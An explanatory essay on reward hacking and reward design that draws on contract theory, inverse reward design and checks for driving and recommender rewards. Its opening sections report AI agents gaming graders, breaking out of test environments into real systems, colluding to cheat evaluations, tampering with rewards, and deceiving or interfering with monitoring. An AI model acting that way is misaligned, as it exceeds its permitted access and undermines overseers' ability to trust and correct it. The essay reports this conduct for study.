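More recently, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

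That is a substantial fall, but Mythos 5 performed unusually badly on related tests, so the newer models look better by comparison. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The test measured recklessness in pursuit of a task, which overlaps only partly with reward hacking.

A lower rate of visible cheating could also mean that models have become better at hiding it. METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. It warned that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since OpenAI had reported that the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. Checking whether a model's conduct has really improved would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

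*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. In two of the comparisons it covers, they generally did, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. A third, *SpecBench*, found less reward hacking in more capable models. The survey finds clearer evidence that the exploits have become more sophisticated.

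Collections of user-reported incidents cannot settle the question, because nobody has verified the reports and the collections leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Systematic samples of ordinary use are more informative. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken review, and classed nearly 2 per cent of them as severe.

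### Does one exploit lead to other misconduct?

A model that learns to cheat on a programming test might also become more willing to misbehave in general. Thaman's review of earlier work gives some support to this idea. In one experiment, training a model on many harmless exploits led it to exploit new tasks and, in some cases, to act harmfully in unrelated ones.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning in the company's production coding environments. They taught the model about possible exploits, either through its instructions or by first training it on documents that described them. The exploits made a failed program appear to pass, for example by ending it before the tests could run. The researchers then tested how the model behaved on unrelated tasks.

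Rogero reports that learning to hack the reward drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped this behavior in casual conversations but not in more complex tasks.

It worked better to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. The model could still cheat, but cheating no longer meant disobeying its instructions, and it led to less misconduct elsewhere. Rogero notes that researchers have only a limited understanding of why this works and that later tests found gaps in the protection.

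The environments were real, but the researchers had given the model knowledge of the exploits instead of waiting for it to discover them. It was also unclear whether the result depended on Anthropic's models and training methods. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026 with four openly available models and competitive programming problems.

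When the instructions described the exploits but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most training conditions. When the models knew of the exploits only from about 70,000 artificial documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them, while the two GPT-OSS models did not.

Misconduct spread much less consistently. One of the worst runs had an overall misconduct rate of 12.8 per cent, but this came mainly from a single test, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65 per cent. A second run of the same model scored 39 per cent on that test. For two models, training on the documents raised the overall rate before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found. Part of the later misconduct may therefore have come from training on documents about reward hacking rather than from reward hacking itself.

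Golechha and colleagues also could not clearly reproduce the benefit of inoculation prompting. They trained one small model with six versions of the instructions, and it learned to cheat under all of them. The highest rates of misconduct on two tests came from versions meant to inoculate it. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence against the method, but it suggests the method may not work equally well on every model.

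Anthropic's 2026 follow-up came closer to an ordinary training run. The company trained an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments it knew were vulnerable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward. The model it was trained from never carried out such attacks.

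The follow-up model behaved well when no grader was apparent and misconduct would not have earned a high reward. Anthropic found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, although sabotage had been one of the main findings in 2025. The pattern fits what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model infers what its grader is likely to reward and adjusts its behaviour to match. Such a model can pass ordinary conduct tests that offer no score.

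This set-up was artificial too, because Anthropic chose environments with known faults and left out much of its usual effort to prevent reward hacking, and the attacks took place in simulations. The company tentatively concluded that reward hacking during training could have contributed to recent real incidents. In a separate investigation of those incidents, it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning behind the worst of them. This reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the simplest version of the reward-hacking explanation.

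The most prominent real incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour for METR over six days at OpenAI's premises. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the agents' communication concerned ways to trick the evaluation's automated scorer into passing them on impossible challenges. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to understand how that scorer worked.

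The agents may have pursued the score because earlier training had rewarded exploits, or because they were instructed to pass and had no honest way to do so. The investigators' conclusion about the motive fits both explanations.

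## In what sense is a reward a contract, and what follows?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are incomplete in much the same way as contracts between people. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Nobody can specify all of this in advance, so people also rely on many unwritten limits. For example, someone who has to pass a test needs no separate rule against breaking into another company's computers to find out how the test is marked.

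One of their examples is a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete but omits exceptions that both sides intend. The farmer need not deliver if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, and the buyer need not pay for rotten peas. Economists call the buyer, who wants something done, the principal, and the farmer, who does it, the agent. A complete contract would fix the agent's payment for every action in every state of the world.

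On paper, a reward function covers every case, since it gives a number for each situation and action. Its gaps are the cases where that number doesn't match what the designers want. If a contract for peas has no term about hurricanes, a court can supply one. A reward function returns a number even in situations its designers never considered, and training uses that number like any other.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons economists give for gaps in contracts and match them with reasons for faults in rewards. Most examples in the last column are not theirs.

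| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The parties did not think of a situation | The designers did not think of it | OpenAI did not foresee the lagoon in CoastRunners |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | More design and engineering costs too much | Sony wrote rules for blame by hand because it had too few labelled collisions |
| A court could not verify the facts | No known method can turn the aim into a usable reward | Nobody has a good measure of the well-being of a recommender's users |
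| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward | Cursor changed Composer's reward after seeing how the model behaved |
| A court will settle disputes | Another party will fill the gaps | YouTube's evaluators judge videos that satisfaction ratings would let through |
| One side gains by leaving something out | The designers withhold information on purpose | Hiding which setting the training data came from can help a network in a new one |

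The last pair is the loosest match. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that machines do not bargain over their rewards as people bargain over contracts.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". I find it convincing that some gap between the reward and the intended goal will remain, but that doesn't excuse any particular gap. The CUDA-L1 researchers, for example, could correct their timer as soon as they noticed its fault. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield set such plain errors aside as less interesting. For the gaps that remain, they want researchers to assume the reward will be partly wrong and design the best one they can.

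### The box-carrier and the vase

Their main example adapts a thought experiment by Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. After training, a vase of water appears in its path. Going round the vase would take time, and the robot loses no reward for knocking it over, so it knocks the vase over.

A person hired for the same job, with a payment for each box and no mention of vases, would walk round the vase because her contract includes implied terms as well as written ones. If she broke the vase, her employer might charge her for it or dismiss her. Other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Implied terms also protect her, since nobody would expect her to finish the job if her employer locked her out.

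Adding a penalty for broken vases would fix this example but not the general problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, so nobody would care about the vase. They then imagine that the vase is sacred, and that the patients believe breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. The right action depends on what the people involved would condemn, which a fixed rule about vases cannot capture.

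A robot would therefore need the human worker's ability to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and to count those actions as losses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need to draw on norms from outside the reward in this way. They offer no experiment to support the conjecture and leave open how to build such a robot.

### Paying less for what is easy to measure

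Implied terms cannot protect everything a contract leaves out. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr described organisations that reward one behaviour but want another. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but mainly reward research. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that this can be sensible when an organisation has to serve two contradictory goals at once.

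In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what an employer should do when it can measure only some of the work. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

A small invented model shows the effect. A delivery driver divides her effort between speed, *s*, which her employer can measure, and care for other road users, *c*, which it cannot. On a flat wage, she puts 4 units of effort into each. Every increase of 1 in the bonus for speed, *b*, adds 2 units of speed and removes 1 unit of care:

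$$s = 4 + 2b, \qquad c = 4 - b$$

The value of her work is *s* × *c*, so speed without any care is worthless.

| Bonus for speed | Speed | Care | Total effort | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, but with the largest one the driver works 50% harder than on the flat wage and produces nothing of value. If care mattered more, so that the value was *s* × *c*², the flat wage would be best, giving a value of 64, compared with 54 for a bonus of 1.

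The table leaves out what the extra effort costs the driver. Holmstrom and Milgrom include this cost. When the worker does some of both tasks and is indifferent to risk, their formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task reduces to

$$\alpha = B_1 - k\,B_2$$

Here *B*₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and *k* is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If a unit of speed is worth 3, a unit of care is worth 4 and *k* is a half, the employer should pay 1 for each unit of speed, a third of what it is worth. If a unit of care is worth 6 and the other values stay the same, the employer should pay nothing for speed.

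In a more extreme version of the model, the worker can switch freely between tasks, so with any bonus she gives all her attention to the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and the completion date is easy to check. Courtesy and attention to detail are hard to measure, and a contractor offered a bonus for speed would neglect them. Such bonuses are common in commercial building, where the work is more standardised and the buyer can check its quality.

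Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to self-driving cars. Designers can fairly reliably reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they cannot easily reward it for making room for other drivers. They might therefore need to weaken the reward for arriving quickly if an unreliable reward for courtesy is to have much effect.

Suppose the self-driving car loses 5 metres of progress when it lets another car merge and earns 12 points for courtesy, but the courtesy detector registers only a third of such cases. The average reward for giving way is then 4 points. If progress earns one point per metre, the car forgoes 5 points each time it gives way, so it learns not to. It learns to give way if progress earns less than 0.8 points per metre.

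Cutting the rate too far causes a different fault. Suppose the detector also mistakes pointless braking for courtesy one time in ten, and each episode of braking loses the car 2 metres of progress. Pointless braking then earns 1.2 points on average, which is more than the lost progress would have earned if the rate is below 0.6 points per metre. Only a rate between 0.6 and 0.8 produces a car that gives way and doesn't brake pointlessly.

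Economists sometimes recommend the opposite: selling the firm to the agent so that it bears all the consequences of its decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a version of this for a system that tags photographs on a social network. Its reward might depend on the size of the network, advertising revenue and bad publicity, as well as on accurate tags. Google's tagging of black people as gorillas probably harmed the company by all these measures, so a broader reward might have discouraged it. But these measures are proxies too, and a single tag has so little effect on revenue that a learning system would struggle to connect the two. Rewarding revenue could also lead the system to sacrifice goals that compete with it, as in the recommender that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagined.

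### Where the comparison breaks down

Weaker incentive pay makes sense only if the worker does something useful without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that people enjoy work up to some limit and, within that limit, are willing to divide their time as the employer prefers. Universities that reward only research get some good teaching for the same reason.

A policy that starts from random weights has no such willingness. If every action earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing. If it is rewarded only for speed, halving the reward halves every policy's return, and the fastest policy still has the highest return. Reducing the reward for speed changed the self-driving car's behaviour only because the reward also included courtesy, which then had relatively more weight.

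A pretrained language model is more like the human worker, because it can already do useful things before reinforcement learning begins. With the usual penalty for drifting from this earlier model, the reference policy π₀, the best policy gives an answer *y* the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy writes careful code 80 per cent of the time and hasty code 20 per cent of the time, and an automatic check gives hasty code a higher score. With β at 1, an advantage of half a point raises the share of hasty code to 29 per cent. One point raises it to 40 per cent, and two points to 65 per cent. Weaker pay therefore preserves more of the good habits the model already had, along with any bad ones.

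*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) builds a principal-agent model around a similar agent, whose response to a reward is moderated by an entropy term. It describes the 2018 paper as mostly a conceptual framework and offers developers a practical method for choosing rewards.

Contracts also require consent. An employee can refuse the terms, ask for more money or resign, whereas training changes a policy without requiring consent. Developers can therefore replace a faulty reward without buying the agent out, which removes one of the main costs of renegotiation between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that cost to return if a future system can resist changes to its reward, but call this part of their argument speculative.

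*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) stretches the comparison further by treating a user's prompt as an implicit offer of a contract, which a language model rejects by failing to converge on the desired output. But a model can fail in this way simply because it was poorly trained, and calling the failure a rejection does not help anyone correct it.

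A finished model also faces no legal penalties. The box-carrier avoids the vase partly because she expects to suffer later if she breaks it, but a model that deletes a customer's files loses nothing unless its developer trains it on the incident. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. It treats this as a condition to measure instead of assuming the agent will respond.

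### Recognising an unwritten term and keeping it

The strongest counterargument is that language models can often recognise implied terms. Unlike the robot in the thought experiment, which knew nothing about vases, a language model has learned from a vast amount of writing about accidents, favours and broken promises. If asked to carry boxes past a vase, it would probably infer that the owner wants the vase intact.

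That supplies only one of the two abilities the box-carrying robot lacked. An agent can then predict what people would condemn, but it still need not count the prediction as a loss. The agents in BAITBENCH, for instance, often recognised an exploit as invalid and submitted it anyway.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents that negotiated contracts with each other in ordinary language and then had to carry them out. The agents got less value from their contracts than a simple rule-based negotiator that made concessions. They also left out contingencies that natural language would have let them express, and they broke contracts when it was convenient.

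This is useful evidence about commitment, but it doesn't settle how a model treats its own developer's wishes. An agent that breaks a contract could benefit its own side at the other side's expense, and the researchers warn that people may encourage their agents to do so for profit, whereas a coding model that cheats on a test usually harms the person it works for. In both cases, the model can state the obligation and still act against it.

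The other recent work adds less. Stańczak and colleagues restate the contract argument for language models in a position paper with no new experiments. One remedy they discuss is constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of principles. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI systems and presents only the application as its contribution. The contracting experiments therefore provide most of the new evidence, and they count against relying on models to fill the gaps unaided.

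### Treating the written reward as evidence

A year before the contract paper, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a robot to allow for gaps in its reward. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it in places that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, so if it follows the reward literally, it drives straight through. But a reward that penalised lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests. The robot should therefore conclude that it can't infer her preferences about lava from her choice of reward.

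The inference starts from a model of the designer. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward *r̃* if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good according to the true reward *r*\*:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V(\tilde r, r^*)\big)$$

Here *V* is the true value of that behaviour, and β measures trust in the designer, so it is higher if she seldom makes mistakes. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the reward she wrote which rewards she might have meant.

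Suppose Alice chose a reward that sends the robot along eight steps of dirt path over one that would have sent it across six steps of grass. If she dislikes grass, so that each grass step counts as −2 and each dirt step as −1, the dirt path is worth −8 and the grass path −12. If she is indifferent and every step counts as −1, they are worth −8 and −6. With β at 1, she would choose the dirt reward 98 per cent of the time in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. If dislike and indifference seemed equally likely beforehand, the robot can infer from her choice that she dislikes grass with a probability of about 89 per cent.

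Neither path contains lava, so changing the assumed value of lava doesn't change any of these figures. If the robot initially assigns equal probabilities to a lava square being worth −10, 0 or +10, those probabilities will be the same after the inference.

The robot still has to choose a route. The short one crosses five squares of dirt and one of lava, while the long one crosses ten squares of dirt. Each square of dirt has a reward of −1. Lava is worth zero on average across the plausible rewards, so a robot that maximises expected reward would take the short route, just as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. If lava is worth −10, the short route is worth −15 and the long one −10, so the robot takes the long route.

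The researchers tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. They counted how often the robot entered a lava square. When the robot could identify each type of terrain directly, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. The method also helped when lava registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on another. The robot went to the location that registered as a target on both.

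In a harder version, the robot received only 50 raw numbers for each square and had no category for lava. Inverse reward design still helped when the designer's reward was calculated from the raw numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

The simulation used no human designers. The researchers picked the written rewards at random in the simpler tests and fixed them in advance in the harder ones, so the results do not show whether the model of Alice describes how people make mistakes. The model does not allow for systematic errors, such as always forgetting the same thing. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, likewise requires a starting probability for each candidate.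 A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable such as a pot of gold.

Another weakness of inverse reward design is that it assumes the written reward produced good behaviour in training. The CoastRunners boat circled in the game it was trained on, so the method, if applied to that game, would count the circling as evidence of what OpenAI wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem in their version of reward hacking by having the proxy and the true objective diverge only after training. Their method can therefore help with situations the designers never saw, but not with behaviour during training that the designers failed to check.

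### What to write down with the reward

A robot can interpret a reward in context only if somebody records the context. Even teams that never use inverse reward design would benefit from stating which situations a reward was written for, such as driving in clear weather, because an engineer who later moves the system to a new setting can then see what has changed. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses this information. It lets designers write a separate reward for each environment, treats each one as evidence, and combines them into a single reward. This made the designers' work easier and improved the results.

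Designers should also list what they know the reward leaves out. They can use Holmstrom and Milgrom's *k* to decide which omissions to worry about, by asking how much of each omitted item the agent would give up to earn a little more reward. BCOOLER's reward left out the building's fans, which may use more energy when the chillers use less. Designers should therefore measure the fans' energy use, limit it or weaken the agent's incentive. Omissions the agent cannot affect need no further work once listed.

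Such a list will never include the situations nobody thought of, so the designers need to name a person or a fallback system to decide what to do when the agent meets one. BCOOLER's fallback was the building's old controller. Companies might name an arbitrator in a contract for the same purpose.

Choosing who decides is partly a political question. Stańczak and colleagues include the objection that their comparison to incomplete contracts treats the problem as the designer's lack of information. Different groups of users may want different things from the same system, and the designer could not settle whose wishes should prevail by gathering more information. On this view, gaps in the objective are an opportunity to give those groups a say. The objection is strongest for recommenders and chatbots, which affect many people who had no part in writing the reward. It matters less for a cooling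 plant whose owner pays the bills and sets the limits.

Finally, designers should plan when to revise the reward. Economists consider it reasonable to leave a contract open when the parties expect to know more later, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this can also apply to rewards. But releasing a system early exposes people to whatever the first version gets wrong, so designers choosing a release date have to consider that risk and what they would learn by waiting. A revision date is of little use unless the team has also decided what would make it change the reward. For the driver in the table, that might be a rise in complaints from other road users while delivery times are still improving.

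## How can a reward be tested before and during deployment?

A team can find some faults in a reward before training by listing a few things the agent might do and calculating the return for each. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied such checks to research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and studied the rewards in ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode, so they had to ask the other researchers for the missing details.

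### Does a crash score better than staying parked?

The simplest check from Knox and colleagues compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anybody would choose the parked car, but of the nine rewards for which the researchers could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where a crash does no real harm.

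The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecks the car. A car that crashes 500 metres into a one-kilometre route earns about 501 points, while a parked car earns none.

A reward can pass this check and still make crashes too cheap. Knox and colleagues therefore also calculate the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If *G* is the return of each kind of trip, that rate is

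$$q = \frac{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

One of the two rewards that passed the first check was for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds.

| Trip | Calculation | Return |
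|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway across | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| No movement before the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

The break-even rate is 1.8/10.9, or 16.5 per cent, so this reward favours driving even if nearly one crossing in six ends in a crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this rate means one collision for every 110 metres driven. To lower the break-even rate to one crash in 10,000 crossings, the designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 points to about 18,000.

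The break-even rate also depends on the time limit. The designers allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view of the intersection, and a car that waits that long loses 3 points instead of 1. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, the break-even rate rises to 35 per cent. The reward therefore allows about twice the crash rate when the driver can see least.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that none of the nine rewards required the car to drive as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the most cautious reward scored driving and not driving equally at a crash rate about 2,000 times that driver's. These rates don't predict how often a trained car would crash. A car that can avoid a collision without giving up reward will usually do so, since crashing loses points or ends the trip.

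Raising the penalty can teach an unskilled car to stay parked. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or increasing the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

More recent rewards can be checked in the same way. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for success, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car earns nothing, then on these terms alone driving scores better on average than staying parked until about 71 per cent of trips end in a collision with a vehicle, or 62.5 per cent in a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. This calculation leaves out the reward's speed and progress terms and any safety mechanism outside the reward.

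*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) avoids the fault in the CARLA reward. Its reward scores driving in blocks of 3.2 seconds, and any collision replaces the block's return with −5, so progress within the block cannot offset the penalty. The break-even collision rate still depends on what good driving earns. If a good block earned 5 points and standing still earned nothing, the rate would be 50 per cent per block, or lower if later reward lost to the crash were included.

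Software can search for faults in a reward more thoroughly than a person checking a few examples. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the reward and the vehicle as a formal model and checks whether they follow rules, such as that the reward must never increase once the situation is unsafe. If a sequence of events breaks a rule, the program returns that sequence as a counterexample before training starts. The program cannot find an exploit that depends on something the model leaves out.

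### Scoring agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of rankings into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of behaviours, and the reward ranks the same pairs by return. The score is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here *P* is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The score ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

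In their driving example, a successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a person ranks that policy below staying parked but agrees with the reward on the other five pairs. The score is then five agreements minus one disagreement, divided by six pairs, or 0.67. This is fairly high even though the one disagreement is about whether to accept a crash on one trip in ten. The coefficient counts all pairs equally, so designers should also read the list of disagreements.

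In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match an expert's choices between 15 pairs of clips. All eleven saw each clip's return, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because so few people took part.

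Agreement on a fixed set of clips is weak evidence of agreement on behaviour unlike anything in the clips. In *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) show that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because optimisation moves the agent away from the situations in the data. They also prove that this can't happen if the error is sufficiently low. The clips should therefore include strange behaviour that scores well. Designers often find such behaviour only by training an agent.

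### What can go wrong with trial and error

Many designers train an agent, watch it and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true objective is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

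Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, the new rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.12 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). They also compared 107 rewards across four learning algorithms. Five of the six pairwise correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the other was 0.25.

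Chance explains some of this reshuffling, because only ten agents were trained per reward in each setting. But the differences remained when the most extreme cases were repeated many more times. With a discount factor of 0.99, agents trained on one reward were fed for an average of between 5,000 and 20,000 of their 400,000 training steps. With the same reward and a discount factor of 0.8, the average was between 87,000 and 102,000.

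Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The researchers could check 22 of the participants for overfitting, meaning a reward that suits one algorithm or setting at the expense of others. Of those 22, 15 (68 per cent) had passed over one of their own rewards that did much better than the one they chose with at least one of three standard algorithms.

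Sixteen of the 30, or 53 per cent, also submitted a reward that failed to describe the task in every layout. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but fewer than half worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to drink indefinitely and never eat, even though the order of the four states seems sensible. An agent can keep collecting 0.3 by staying beside the water, but it risks becoming thirsty if it walks to the food. Most participants chose their numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how the rewards would add up over time.

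Good behaviour after such tuning is therefore evidence about one combination of reward, algorithm, settings and environment. An engineer who later changes any of these, or trains for longer, needs to test the reward again. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to specify the task and one to help the agent learn. Engineers can then tune the learning reward freely and judge every agent by the task reward.

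Watching agents is still useful because designers can learn from their behaviour that they measured the wrong outcome. Knox and colleagues accept changing the task specification for that reason, but not merely to help the agent learn. They found no blatant loopholes in the published driving rewards, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them. Booth and colleagues studied only one small grid, so their percentages may not apply to other tasks.

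### Trying to break the reward

Training tests a reward more thoroughly when the team uses it to look for exploits rather than to produce a well-behaved agent. The team can run a learning algorithm at least as strong as the one it plans to release, in an isolated simulator and for longer than it would train the product, then inspect the highest-scoring behaviour. A strong algorithm is needed because some exploits appear only in capable agents, as when cars stopped on the slip road in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation.

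Watching a single video clip would have been enough to see that the agent flipped its Lego brick instead of stacking it. DeepMind notes that a fuller description of stacking would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Testing in a simulator with perfect sensors would not have revealed BCOOLER's use of the offset between two real thermometers.

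Odd behaviour can come from a faulty reward or from poor learning. To tell which, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of what the agent did and of the same behaviour with the fault edited out, then comparing the two. If a delivery robot circles the block before every delivery, for example, and removing the circle lowers its return from 12 to 10, the reward encourages circling. If removing the circle raises the return, the agent has not learned the task well.

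During these runs, the team should log measures of the task that the reward never uses. A count of completed laps would have shown that the CoastRunners boat wasn't finishing the race, even if no one had watched it. A logged measure is less useful if it shares a weakness with the reward. If the same camera had supplied both the reward and a count of successful grasps, the gripper that hovered between the camera and an object could have raised both without grasping anything.

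Training an agent for every candidate reward takes a lot of compute, as Muslimani and colleagues point out, so it makes sense to use calculations to reject obviously flawed rewards before training.

### Checks on a live system

Some faults appear only when real people use the system. Each of the following checks would catch some exploits and miss others:

| Check | Exploit it would catch | Exploit it would miss |
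|---|---|---|
| Staged release to a growing share of users | A booking agent that often claims success when its booking tool fails | A harmful answer that only one user in 10,000 triggers |
| A/B test with measures kept out of training | Misleading titles that raise clicks but lower survey ratings | Code that passes its tests but has a security hole |
| Long-term holdout group that keeps the old policy | A feed that raises viewing today but makes people less likely to return | Padded videos that creators publish for everyone, including the holdout group |
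| Alarm on changes in behaviour | A coding model that avoids difficult edits by asking questions | An exploit already present when the team recorded normal behaviour |

In a staged release, larger stages are more likely to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a stage with 1,000 users has a 90 per cent chance of containing no cases. With 30,000 users, that chance falls to 5 per cent. The team also needs time between stages for complaints to arrive, and a tested way to restore the previous version.

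An A/B test checks the reward only if it measures something the reward leaves out, such as the survey answers that YouTube keeps out of training. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update included no measure of sycophancy. The team running a test should also report results for separate groups of users, since an average can hide serious harm to a small minority.

A holdout group can reveal losses that build up slowly. For example, a new feed might add 2 per cent to the daily viewing of everyone who still uses the service, but drive away an extra 0.1 per cent of users each day. A two-week test would show a gain. Total viewing would fall below the holdout group's after about 20 days, and after 90 days it would be 7 per cent lower. To detect this loss, the company has to count everyone it originally assigned to each group. If it counts only people who are still active, the new feed will appear to be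 2 per cent better throughout.

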